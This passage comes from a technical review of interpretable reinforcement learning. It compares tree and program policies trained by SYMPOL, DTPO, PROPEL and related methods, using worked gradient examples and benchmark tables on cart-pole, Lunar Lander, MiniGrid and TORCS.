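Kohler and colleagues think so, calling further work on the partial-observability problem "a bad research direction". They recommend either imitation or fixed-shape trees whose tests can be trained with gradient methods. They add that IBMDPs leave other problems open, such as how to choose which thresholds the agent can test and which $\zeta$ will produce a tree of the desired size.

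This is sensible advice for someone who needs a readable controller now. The experiments show that standard algorithms on an IBMDP are unreliable even when the answer is a single test, and the cart-pole results suggest that larger problems are no easier. As a forecast about research, however, the advice goes beyond the evidence. Four squares and one reward scheme are a narrow base, that scheme halves the best tree's advantage, and the asymmetric algorithms solved the task every time with the right settings. Imitation's ease of use also doesn't help with tasks like PotholeWorld, where copying a fixed teacher is the wrong approach.

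In *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) address the problem that changing one choice in a memoryless policy alters the value of the others. Their algorithm changes the policy at a single time step, then updates its estimates of where the agent is likely to be and what each state is worth before making another change. They prove that the return never falls and that the algorithm stops at a local optimum, a policy that no change at a single time step can improve. In their tests it was much faster than policy gradients.

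The algorithm is not yet a way to learn trees. Its policy may follow a different rule at every time step, which in an IBMDP would mean a different tree at each step, and a local optimum may still be a poor policy. Requiring the same tree at every step would bring back the dependence between choices that the algorithm was designed to avoid.

Kohler and colleagues advise against IBMDPs, not against direct reinforcement learning as a whole, since the fixed-shape trees they recommend also learn from reward. Such a tree receives the full state as input and applies all its tests within one time step, so the agent never has to act at a root where it knows nothing about the state.

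## SYMPOL and DTPO: training a tree with policy gradients

Fixed-shape trees avoid the hidden-state problem of iterative bounding MDPs. But the policy gradient, the most common way to train a policy on reward, needs derivatives, and the derivatives of the trees' tests are still zero.

The method starts with a policy that gives each action a probability. The agent plays for a while and picks its actions at random with those probabilities. For each step, the training program then estimates the advantage $A_t$, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. Actions with a positive advantage become a little more likely, and actions with a negative one a little less:

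$$\Delta\phi=\eta\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $\phi$ is the policy's adjustable numbers, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\nabla_\phi$ is the list of derivatives with respect to those numbers. The formula contains a derivative of the policy but not of the environment, so the agent can learn without knowing the environment's rules. Hard tests make a useful derivative of the policy difficult to obtain.

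A second model, the critic, estimates the value of each state, which makes the advantages less noisy. Only the training program uses the critic, so it can be a neural network without making the finished policy harder to read. Most of the experiments below use PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that discourages changing an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update.

### Soft trees and what hardening costs

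Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each test with a smooth one. A soft node with feature weights $\beta$, threshold $b$ and steepness $\alpha$ computes

$$\mu(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\beta\cdot s-b)}},$$

and a soft tree with one node blends its two leaves:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\mu(s)\,p_{\text{yes}}(a)+(1-\mu(s))\,p_{\text{no}}(a).$$

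The derivative with respect to $b$ is $-\alpha\mu(1-\mu)(p_{\text{yes}}-p_{\text{no}})$. It is largest for states near the boundary and shows which way to move the threshold.

Silva and colleagues chose policy gradients over Q-learning after studying a chain of four states, where the best threshold is 2.5. The Q-learning update vanished at five thresholds, only one of them 2.5, while the policy gradient vanished at just one, either 2.465 or 2.535 depending on the starting state. The example is tiny, but later work on trees has mostly used policy gradients too.

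A soft tree is hard to read, because every state goes down every branch at once. To get a readable tree, Silva and colleagues kept only the feature with the largest weight in each node, rescaled the threshold, made the step abrupt, and gave each leaf its most probable action. The result can be quite a different policy. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, show the root of a soft cart-pole tree, which applies the smooth step to

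$$-1.14x-0.30v+0.94\theta+0.11\omega+0.99.$$

If only the weight with the largest magnitude is kept, the test becomes $x<0.87$ and no longer depends on the pole. When the cart is centred and the pole is upright and still, an ordinary sigmoid sends the state 73% one way and 27% the other, while the hardened test sends it entirely one way.

Silva and colleagues measured the damage on four tasks. Besides trees, they trained rule lists, which are trees where the "yes" branch of every test ends in a leaf.

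| Policy | Cart-pole | Lunar Lander | Wildfire tracking | StarCraft II skirmish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| The same, hardened | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| The same, hardened | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Tree cloned from the best model | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

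On cart-pole, hardening barely lowered the tree's score but lowered the rule list's by about 86 points. On Lunar Lander, it ruined the performance of both. Even so, the hardened trees did better than the cloned trees on all four tasks. Soft trees that are hardened at the end are still in use, for example in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025).

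### Hard tests with borrowed derivatives

The alternative is to harden the tree before every decision during training, so that there is nothing left to convert at the end. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, did this with the straight-through trick, which fits in one line:

$$h=h_{\text{hard}}+h_{\text{soft}}-\mathrm{stop}(h_{\text{soft}}).$$

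The function "stop" returns its input unchanged, but the software treats the result as a constant when it computes derivatives. The two soft terms cancel in value, so the tree acts on the hard test. Only the soft term outside "stop" contributes to the derivative, so training uses the slope of the soft test. Paleja and colleagues put a short linear formula in each leaf, which suits tasks such as steering, where the action is a number.

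SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, uses the same technique for ordinary axis-aligned trees with a fixed action or number in each leaf. It builds on GradTree, an earlier classification method. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature. When the tree makes a decision, the node uses only the feature with the highest score.

Suppose a tree for cart-pole has one test, $\omega>0.1$. Each leaf stores the log-odds of pushing right, which are 1 in the "yes" leaf (a probability of 73%) and −1 in the "no" leaf (27%). The pole is leaning right by $\theta=0.03$ and rotating right at $\omega=0.05$, so the test fails and the state lands in the "no" leaf. The agent happens to push right anyway, and this turns out well, with an advantage of 2.

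Raising the log-odds in the "no" leaf raises the log-probability of the push at a rate of $1-0.27=0.73$. Multiplied by the advantage, that gives 1.46, which is the whole gradient for this leaf. The threshold needs two more factors. Switching the test from "no" to "yes" would raise the log-odds by 2. The true effect of a small change in the threshold on the test is zero, but the sigmoid at $0.05-0.1=-0.05$ has a slope of about 0.25, and the straight-through trick uses that. The gradient is therefore $1.46\cdot2\cdot(-0.25)=-0.73$. The feature scores work in a similar way, with an additional factor of $s_j-b_j$, the distance from feature $j$ to its own threshold, which for $\theta$ is 0 here. With a learning rate of 0.1, one plain gradient step gives:

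| Stored number | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "right" in the "no" leaf | −1 | 1.46 | −0.85 |
| Log-odds of "right" in the "yes" leaf | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold for $\omega$ | 0.1 | −0.73 | 0.027 |
| Score of $\omega$ | 0.6 | −0.037 | 0.596 |
| Score of $\theta$ | 0.4 | 0.022 | 0.402 |

The change in the leaf alone would have raised the probability of pushing right from 27% to 30%. But the threshold has also moved below 0.05, so the state now lands in the other leaf and the probability rises to 73%. The score of $\theta$ has moved closer to that of $\omega$, because a test on the angle would already have put this state in the better leaf. If updates from many states change the scores in the same direction, the node will eventually test the angle.

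### Keeping the tree steady

The same example shows why this kind of training is unstable. One lucky push moved every state with $\omega$ between 0.027 and 0.1 into a different leaf. In a deeper tree, a change at the root also changes which tests the affected states go through next.

SYMPOL's main defence is to average over more and more experience. At first the agent takes only a few hundred or a few thousand steps between updates, so it learns quickly from its early, bad policies. The number of steps then doubles in stages until it is 128 times as large, and the batch for each gradient grows with it. SYMPOL also uses weight decay to pull the feature scores and leaf values towards zero, so that no choice becomes too hard to change. It doesn't apply weight decay to the thresholds, because a small threshold is no better than a large one. The best settings found by tuning also change the thresholds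 slowly, with a learning rate of about 0.001 or lower on the control tasks.

Marton and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and scaled the returns so that the best version scored about 1. The average fell from 0.99 to 0.87 without weight decay, to 0.60 with a constant number of steps between updates, and to 0.37 with a constant batch size. Making the critic a tree as well reduced the average most, to 0.08, and cut the cart-pole score from 500 to 136. A small tree can choose good actions, but apparently it cannot estimate values accurately enough to serve as the critic.

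### Against distilled and hardened trees

Each method trained for a million steps, with five runs and five test episodes per run. SYMPOL's trees had a depth of 7. The distilled trees were fitted to about 12,500 decisions that the neural network made over 25 episodes.

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Hardened soft tree | Soft tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
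| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 128 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −205 | −77 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | −221 | −124 | 241 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 94 | 97 | 96 | −10 | −4 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −1,343 | −310 | −191 |
| Average nodes | 50.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 | 16.5 | – | – |

SYMPOL was clearly the best of the readable policies on the pendulum and the lander, and it used fewer nodes than the distilled trees. On mountain car and acrobot, a distilled tree did equally well. The node counts are for pruned trees, where tests whose outcome is already certain have been removed. A full tree of depth 7 has 255 nodes, so most of SYMPOL's tests had become redundant during training.

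Fifty nodes is still a lot for some of these tasks. The cart-pole trees averaged 39 nodes, although a tree with two tests gets a perfect score. One had 59 nodes, with the useful tests of the pole near the root and many needless tests of the cart's position further down. The mountain-car tree is easier to follow. Its main rule is to accelerate left when the velocity is negative and right when it is positive, which is the one-symbol policy that Hein and colleagues found by evolution.

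Trees did better on MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles where the best policies score about 0.96. The agent sees a three-by-three view of objects, which suits yes-or-no tests. SYMPOL and the distilled trees scored about the same on a puzzle with a key and a door, and in a small room with a gap in a lava barrier. The distilled trees were slightly ahead on DistShift, at 0.95 against 0.94. In an empty room with a random starting position, SYMPOL scored 0.96 and the distilled trees scored 0.58 and 0.85, although their teacher had scored 0.96. In a larger lava room, SYMPOL scored 0.95 and the teacher network only 0.76, so the distilled trees were learning from a weak policy.

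Marton and colleagues measured the loss from conversion with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread. A value above 0.8 counts as large. They compared the model's validation score during training with the readable tree's test score. Averaged over the five control tasks, d was 3.4 and 2.5 for the distilled trees, 3.1 for the hardened trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL.

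The individual values behind SYMPOL's figure range from −1.04 on mountain car to 0.47 on the pendulum and happen to cancel out. Nothing was converted, so these values are differences between two rounds of testing. The raw scores are more informative for the other methods. On Lunar Lander, the network scored 256 in validation, while the smaller tree distilled from it scored −197.

### Lunar Lander

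A policy trained without conversion can still perform poorly. SYMPOL scored −57 on Lunar Lander, where the network scored 241. The limits of trees on a task with eight features may not explain the whole gap. In *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and colleagues, 2024), VIPER trees of depth 5 averaged 87 on the same task. Any tree of depth 5 can also be represented at depth 7, so if the two set-ups are comparable, SYMPOL's policy class contains trees that score at least 140 points higher than those its training found.

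The same result casts doubt on the distilled trees in the comparison. Marton and colleagues also ran VIPER at depth 5 and got −200. The two groups' VIPER scores differ by nearly 300 points, which is more than most of the differences between methods. Presumably one group had a better teacher or more data.

Panda and colleagues object to the straight-through trick itself, because the gradient it substitutes is wrong at every test and the errors can add up over a long training run. Their evidence comes from a simulated two-legged walker, where the trees of Paleja and colleagues scored 301 at depth 6, 177 at depth 7 and 112 at depth 8, even though a deeper tree can represent any policy that a shallower one can.

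Their own method, DTSemNet, avoids the trick when the actions are discrete. It represents the tree as a small network that makes exactly the same decisions. For each test, the network computes the signed distance $z$ from the boundary and splits it into $\max(z,0)$ and $\max(-z,0)$, one of which is always zero. Each leaf sums these numbers over all the tests, except those that would contradict its own path. The leaf that the state belongs to omits only zeros, so it has the highest total. All these steps have ordinary derivatives.

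With 32 leaves, DTSemNet scored 252.5 on Lunar Lander, against 245 for a network with the same number of parameters. Oblique trees trained with a straight-through method scored 184, and Paleja and colleagues' axis-aligned trees scored −85. The gap between 184 and 252.5 is a fair estimate of how much the straight-through approximation lowered the score, and most of the gap between −85 and 184 probably comes from using axis-aligned instead of oblique tests. VIPER could pass 200 with axis-aligned tests, but only with more than 1,300 leaves. DTSemNet's trees are also hard to read, because a full tree with 32 leaves has 31 tests, each with eight weights and a threshold, or 279 numbers in total.

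### The agent that followed the wall

In DistShift, a MiniGrid puzzle, the agent has to get around a strip of lava and reach a goal, which is always in the top right corner during training. SYMPOL solved it every time. When Marton and colleagues read the tree, they found a rule that kept an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and a rule against stepping into lava. The tree had no rule for seeking the goal, and the agent reached it because the wall led to that corner.

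This is a case of goal misgeneralization, where an agent learns a skill but not the purpose its designers intended. Marton and colleagues confirmed this by moving the goal and the lava to random positions. The agent got stuck at the lava, and in one run walked straight past the goal. Neural networks trained on the original puzzle failed in the same way, but nobody could have found this by inspecting their weights.

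Once retrained with random positions, the tree solved the new puzzles. Its seven tests make the agent turn towards a goal on either side, turn away from lava ahead, and otherwise walk on until a wall is two squares away. Reading the tree also reveals a gap. If a wall is two squares ahead, the goal is diagonally ahead to the right, and the square on the right is free of lava, the agent moves forward without checking for lava in front. This layout may never occur, depending on how the puzzle places its objects.

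This kind of check does not require direct training. Marton and colleagues argue that a distilled tree may misrepresent the network, which is true if the network remains the deployed policy. On DistShift, the distilled trees scored at least as well as SYMPOL's, so one could have deployed a distilled tree and inspected it instead.

### DTPO: refitting the tree

DTPO (decision tree policy optimization), the 2024 method of Vos and Verwer, never differentiates the tree. It computes the gradient with respect to the tree's predictions, uses that to work out better predictions, and has standard tree-fitting software learn them:

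1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Run the policy for 10,000 steps and estimate the advantages with a neural-network critic.
3. For each recorded state, shift the logarithms $l_t$ of the action probabilities along the gradient of the objective $L$ and turn them back into probabilities: $Y_t=\mathrm{softmax}(l_t+\eta\nabla L(l_t))$.
4. Fit a new regression tree, a tree that predicts numbers, to the targets $Y_t$.
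5. Keep the new tree if it improves the objective, and return to step 2.

In the cart-pole example above, with the gradient taken separately for each step and a learning rate of 1, the target for pushing right rises from 27% to about 87%. The new leaf that contains this state then averages this target with those of the other states in the leaf, so one lucky push has little influence.

The tests in DTPO's tree are hard from the start, but the leaves hold probabilities, and a readable policy needs one action per leaf. Every ten iterations, DTPO therefore copies the tree, rounds each leaf's probabilities to a single action, and evaluates the copy. After 1,500 iterations, it returns the copy that performed best. The leaves still have to be hardened, but DTPO measures performance after rounding, so its choice of tree accounts for any loss.

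DTPO needs a large batch because it builds a new tree each round, and anything learned earlier is lost if the current batch doesn't show it. A neural network, by contrast, keeps what it learned earlier in its weights. Vos and Verwer used up to 50,000 steps per round for harder tasks.

They compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves. VIPER had the higher average on ten and DTPO on seven, though several differences are within the error. These six show the pattern:

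| Task | VIPER | Its teacher (Q-network) | DTPO | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367 | 306 | 494 | 493 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −207 | −154 | −628 | −149 |
| Frozen Lake 12×12 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3D navigation | 0 | 0 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

VIPER failed at 3D navigation and the tiger's hunt because its teacher failed, and DTPO did badly on the lake, where PPO did even worse. Much of the comparison therefore reflects the difference between Q-learning and policy gradients more than the trees. Tic-tac-toe is a better test of copying, because VIPER's tree fell short of a nearly perfect teacher. On the pendulum, PPO found an excellent network, so DTPO's poor result must come from the tree or the way DTPO fits it. VIPER's tree of the same size did far better, which suggests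 that the fitting is the problem.

On the lake, OMDT, which is given the whole map, found a tree with eight leaves that reaches the goal 66% of the time. DTPO was allowed up to 16 leaves and reached the goal 15% of the time. The agent gets no reward on this map until it reaches the goal, so a policy gradient has little signal to learn from if the agent almost never gets there.

### Growing the tree one test at a time

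*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) also starts from a single leaf but never rebuilds the tree. Each leaf stores a Q-value for every action and a list of tests that could split it. For each test, the algorithm keeps separate Q-values for the two sides and records how often the agent visits each side. It estimates a test's gain as the rise in the best Q-value on each side, weighted by visits.

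The leaf splits only if the best gain exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the algorithm multiplies the threshold by 0.9999 and the agent takes another step. After a split, the threshold returns to its starting value, so the Q-values in the new leaves have time to become accurate before the next split.

On a simulated robot that has to reach a goal around obstacles, the algorithm produced trees with about 20 nodes and an average reward of −18.6. An older tree-growing method, which splits a leaf whenever its Q-values seem to come from two different distributions, needed 194 nodes and got −75.7. With settings chosen to keep the trees small, Roth and colleagues got seven-node trees in all ten runs. Nine scored about −18.8, and one failed.

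The trees probably reach that size so regularly because the threshold takes a long time to decay. It started at 10 million, and at a factor of 0.9999 per step it needs about 160,000 steps to fall to 1. A run of 500,000 steps therefore has time for about three splits, which make a tree of seven nodes. With starting thresholds above 100 million, the reward collapsed, presumably because only two splits fitted into the run. The starting threshold thus limits the tree partly by limiting how many splits there is time for, and someone who wants a small tree for a harder task may need to train for longer.

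### Which trees each method can find

Conservative Q-Improvement can build only trees in which every test looked worthwhile when the algorithm added it. It cannot later remove or replace a test, so an early mistake stays at the root. Its Q-values can also be misleading, because a leaf that covers several different situations has the hidden-state problem described in the previous section.

DTPO can change the root in any round. It limits the total number of leaves, so one branch can have ten tests and another none. But the fitting software still picks one test at a time, the same limitation that made VIPER's small trees do badly on XOR. Spare leaves can make up for this. DTPO got a perfect score on XOR with 16 leaves, although four are enough.

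SYMPOL adjusts all its tests together, so in principle it can find pairs of tests that are useful only in combination. It can represent any axis-aligned tree up to its chosen depth, including lopsided ones, because pruning removes redundant tests. At depth 7, however, it can't represent a tree with even one branch of eight tests. A more serious limit is that each update makes only a small change to the current tree, so training may not reach a better tree if the trees in between perform worse. Marton and colleagues searched 60 combinations of settings for every task, and SYMPOL still scored far below the network on Lunar Lander.

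## PROPEL: alternating between reward and imitation

SYMPOL and DTPO both rely on the regular structure of a tree. Programs are less regular because they can do arithmetic, call ready-made controllers and use earlier sensor readings. There is also no gradient from one program's text to another's. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) used a neural teacher to guide a search for programs. A year later, PROPEL let the teacher change along with the program.

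### A racing program copied from a network

The main test was TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the agent receives 29 sensor readings and sets the accelerator and the steering. The policy language allows far too many programs to search blindly, so a person first writes a template that fixes their general form. The racing template allows "if" tests that choose between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering device that moves a reading towards a target. Its output adds up three terms, which depend on the present error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. The search has to find the tests, the targets and the coefficients. On a track called Aalborg it found this rule for the accelerator, here in plainer notation:

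```
target = 0.44 if |TrackPos| < 0.001 else 0.40
error  = target - RPM[now]
accelerate = 3.97 * error
           + 0.01 * (sum of the last 5 errors)
           + 48.79 * (RPM[previous] - RPM[now])
```

The rule sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. It uses only two of the 29 sensors.

Verma and colleagues call the search neurally directed program search (NDPS):

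1. Train a neural network to drive, and record its sensor readings and actions over a lap.
2. Generate a pool of programs that imitate the network, race them all, and start from the one with the highest reward.
3. Make variants of the current program by removing parts and regrowing them from the template. Tune the numbers in each variant, and keep the variant whose outputs are closest to the network's.
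4. Race the new program and add the states it reached to the data, as in DAgger.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

The resulting program lapped an easy track in 62 seconds and Aalborg in 159, compared with the network's 54 and 110. Without the teacher, a 12-hour search found no program that could finish Aalborg, and its program for the easy track took 127 seconds a lap. Without the template, or without step 4, the search found no program that could complete either track. The "if" tests mattered least, since a version without them was only 0.04 seconds slower on the easy track and 6 seconds slower on Aalborg.

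Reward affects only which program this search starts from and when it stops. In between, the search selects the program closest to the network, which learned to drive without regard to what the template can express, so the imitation gap arises again. Also, if the fixed teacher is bad, a faithful copy of it will be bad too.

### Adding a network and taking it away again

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PROPEL to get around both problems. It improves a program in cycles:

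1. Start with a program $\pi$, which a person may have written.
2. Add the output of a small neural correction $f$ to the program's output: $h(s)=\pi(s)+\lambda f(s)$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1.
3. Hold the program fixed and train $f$ by policy gradient, so that the combination $h$ earns more reward.
4. Use $h$ as the teacher and fit a new program to it with DAgger. This is the projection.
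5. Discard $f$ and return to step 2 with the new program.

The sum in step 2 makes sense for a steering angle but not for a choice between "left" and "right", so this version of PROPEL needs continuous actions.

A made-up steering task shows one cycle. A car is 1 or 2 metres off the centre line, equally often whatever it did before, and the program is a proportional controller that steers back by $a=kx$, where $x$ is the distance. Suppose the ideal correction is 0.2 at 1 metre and 1.6 at 2 metres, and errors at 1 metre cost ten times as much because of traffic. The loss is then

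$$L=10(a_1-0.2)^2+(a_2-1.6)^2,$$

and no single $k$ brings it to zero. At $k=0.3$, the derivatives with respect to the two corrections are 2 and −2. With a learning rate of 0.05, one gradient step teaches the neural part to add −0.1 at 1 metre and 0.1 at 2 metres. The projection then fits a new $k$ by least squares: $(1\cdot0.2+2\cdot0.7)/(1^2+2^2)=0.32$.

| Policy | Correction at 1 m | Correction at 2 m | Loss |
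|---|---|---|---|
| Old program, $k=0.3$ | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Program plus neural part | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| New program, $k=0.32$ | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.07 |

The gradient step reduced the loss by 0.29, and the projection raised it again by almost 0.26. The small net reductions accumulate over repeated cycles, and after ten cycles $k$ reaches 0.369. The best possible value is 0.371, which gives a loss of 1.03.

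Copying a perfect teacher once gives a much worse program. The teacher's corrections are 0.2 and 1.6, so least squares gives $k=0.68$ and a loss of 2.36, more than twice the loss of PROPEL's starting program. Weighting errors at 1 metre ten times as heavily, an approach similar to VIPER's, would also give $k=0.371$ here, but only because each decision is independent of the others. In other tasks, VIPER estimates the loss from a mistake as if the teacher took over afterwards, whereas PROPEL's neural part learns while the program still supplies most of each action.

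### What the guarantee covers

Verma and colleagues analyse PROPEL as a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that take a gradient step in a large space and then return to the nearest allowed point. Restated for rewards, their bound after $T$ cycles is

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(\pi_t)\Big]=O\Big(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac1T+\epsilon}+\beta\Big).$$

PROPEL's bound limits the average shortfall relative to the best program in the class, not relative to a teacher. If $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ are zero, this shortfall goes to zero as the cycles continue. DAgger's bound doesn't guarantee this for a student that is too small to match its teacher.

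$\sigma$ measures the random noise in the gradient estimates, and $\beta$ measures their systematic error. A small $\lambda$ reduces the noise because the fixed program determines most of each action, but in the worst case $\sigma$ grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

The term $\epsilon$ is the distance between the program that the imitation step found and the program in the class closest to $h$. More practice runs make it smaller. It does not include the distance between $h$ and that closest program, so $\epsilon$ can be zero even when every program in the class imitates $h$ very badly. In the steering example, $\epsilon$ is zero in every cycle, even though the projection loses most of the gain.

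The proof can leave this loss out because it assumes a convex cost. Roughly, this means that averaging the actions of two policies must never give a higher cost than the average of their two costs. The steering task satisfies this, but driving in general doesn't, because one policy may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, and averaging their actions would steer the car into it. The set of programs must also be convex. Verma and colleagues suggest achieving that by choosing at random between programs, which would make the policy harder to read.

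Without these conditions, or with steps that are too large, the projection can lose more than the gradient step gained. Suppose the neural part in the steering example is strong enough to reach the ideal corrections and trains until it does. Every projection then gives $k=0.68$, whatever the starting program, and PROPEL becomes one-time distillation again. The size of $\lambda f$ matters in practice because single gradient steps are tiny and PROPEL therefore takes many of them per cycle.

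PROPEL also never rejects a worse program. It returns the last one, although the bound applies to the average of all of them. Testing every program and keeping the best, as VIPER and DTPO do, would be an easy safeguard. In Verma and colleagues' plots, the median lap time does improve over the cycles, so the projections didn't usually undo the gains on these tracks.

### Five tracks and two classic tasks

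The racing experiments used 25 runs per track. The neural network learned with DDPG, a policy-gradient method for continuous actions, over 600 episodes. NDPS and VIPER each copied such a network once. PROPEL started from a slow, hand-written PID controller. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs that crashed.

| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
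|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| Neural network | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| NDPS program | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| VIPER tree | 84 (24%) | 88 (28%) | 111 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
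| PROPEL tree | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |

The copies crashed exactly as often as the network on every track, presumably because a run with a bad teacher produced a bad student. PROPEL's policies crashed less often and were faster than the corresponding copies, though the tree was only slightly faster on Aalborg. A crash counts as an infinite lap time, so fewer crashes also improve the median lap time. The trees were faster than the programs, but the paper doesn't give their size, and they may be too large to read.

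Much of PROPEL's advantage on the two hardest tracks comes from its starting point. When Verma and colleagues started it from the DDPG networks instead, it crashed in 68% and 92% of runs there, as the networks did. On the easier tracks, alternation helped even when PROPEL started from the networks. Its programs' lap times of 98, 108 and 140 seconds were all better than those of the NDPS programs. Crashes fell to 12% on G-Track and 8% on E-Road but rose to 48% on Aalborg.

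The classic control tasks separate the two effects better, because the teachers there were good:

| Policy | Mountain car, continuous | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 0.6 | −876 |
| Neural network (DDPG) | 97.2 | −133 |
| NDPS program | 67.0 | −436 |
| VIPER tree | 64.9 | −394 |
| PROPEL program | 95.6 | −188 |
| PROPEL tree | 96.6 | −139 |

PROPEL closed most of the gap between the copies and the network, but the copies may have been weaker than they needed to be. Marton and colleagues' distilled trees matched their network on continuous mountain car. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) also copied fixed teachers on the pendulum and found simple programs that did almost as well as the teachers. A more careful search can therefore close some of the same gap without alternating between reward and imitation.

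### Do programs generalise better?

Both racing papers also claimed that programs cope better than networks with new tracks. In 2018, the NDPS programs completed all four unseen tracks, while the networks crashed on every one. The 2019 results cover 20 combinations of a training track and a different test track. PROPEL's programs usually finished the test track in ten of them, its trees in five and the networks in two. But in eight of the 20, the networks had trained on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, and most of those networks couldn't complete their own training track. In the other 12, the programs usually finished in five, the trees in three and the networks in two.

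Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the networks failed because they drove too fast. A network that learns on an easy track never needs to slow down, so it crashes at the first sharp bend on another track. They changed the reward to favour slower driving and trained new networks. With the original reward, all three networks crashed on the unseen tracks. With the new reward, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track. Of those, 76% also completed one new track and 69% the other. Only four of 15 learned to complete Aalborg, the harder training track, but all four also completed both of its test tracks.

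The 2019 lap times fit this explanation. PROPEL's trees were faster than its programs but finished on fewer new tracks. The programs trained on Aalborg and Alpine-2 generalised best, but they took 201 to 231 seconds on G-Track and E-Road, around twice as long as programs trained on those tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues go further and conjecture that the programs would stop generalising if the program search optimised the return better.

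The second test used Karel, a small robot on a grid. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, had found that programs learned on small grids still worked on 100-by-100 grids, while neural networks did not. One of those networks received the whole grid as input, whereas the programs tested only the squares around the robot. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view plus the robot's last action, which is needed to distinguish climbing a staircase from descending it. That network generalised to the large grids and did better than the programs. The local view wasn't enough by itself, since a more complicated network with a memory also had it and often failed even on small grids.

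The parking results were less clear, and neither kind of policy was dependable. The agents trained on leaving a parking space and were then tested on tighter ones. Programs solved 26% of the training cases and 16% of the tighter ones, while networks solved 86% and 18%. Two of the 30 programs solved every tighter case, but none of the 15 networks did.

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2026), the team's later version of the paper, attributes much of the reported advantage to differences in experimental set-up. It states that generalisation requires a policy class that contains a policy that generalises and a search that can find it. On TORCS and Karel, both programmatic and neural classes appear to contain such a policy. A template can help the search by excluding distracting inputs, but so can giving a network fewer inputs. Neural racing policies have also improved since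 2019. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) reports that a single policy generalised reliably to 100 unseen vehicles in the simulator Gran Turismo 7.

Programs might have an advantage where a task needs an explicit data structure, such as a list of squares still to explore. Rajabpour and colleagues built a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works. A program written by a language model solved every test maze, while networks with a memory averaged a return of about 0.1 out of 1. But the program could read the complete map and the position of the goal, while the task as they describe it lets the agent sense only the squares around it. If the networks had only that local view, the result doesn't separate the effect of the program from that of its inputs. *EliteTable* (2026), whose method also revises program code directly, calls for matched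 comparisons with neural training but does not provide one.

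## Control equations: evolved for reward or fitted to a neural network

The racing comparisons changed both the starting policy and the training method, so they don't show how much the objective alone matters. Hein and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using genetic programming to search for short control equations with two different scores. One score was an equation's return on a learned world model. The other was its error in reproducing a neural network's actions, which is called symbolic regression.

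### Breeding equations

Genetic programming stores each equation as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the leaves. It builds each new generation mostly by crossover, which swaps branches between two parent trees.

Take two parents for cart-pole, where the output is the force on the cart. The first is $5\theta+x$ and the second is $(\omega+v)/2$. Crossover cuts off the $x$ in the first and the $\omega+v$ in the second, then exchanges them. On the complexity scale from the first section, where a division costs 2 points and every other symbol used here costs 1, the result is:

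| | Equation | Symbols | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | $5\theta+x$ | 5, ×, θ, +, x | 5 |
| Parent | $(\omega+v)/2$ | ω, +, v, ÷, 2 | 6 |
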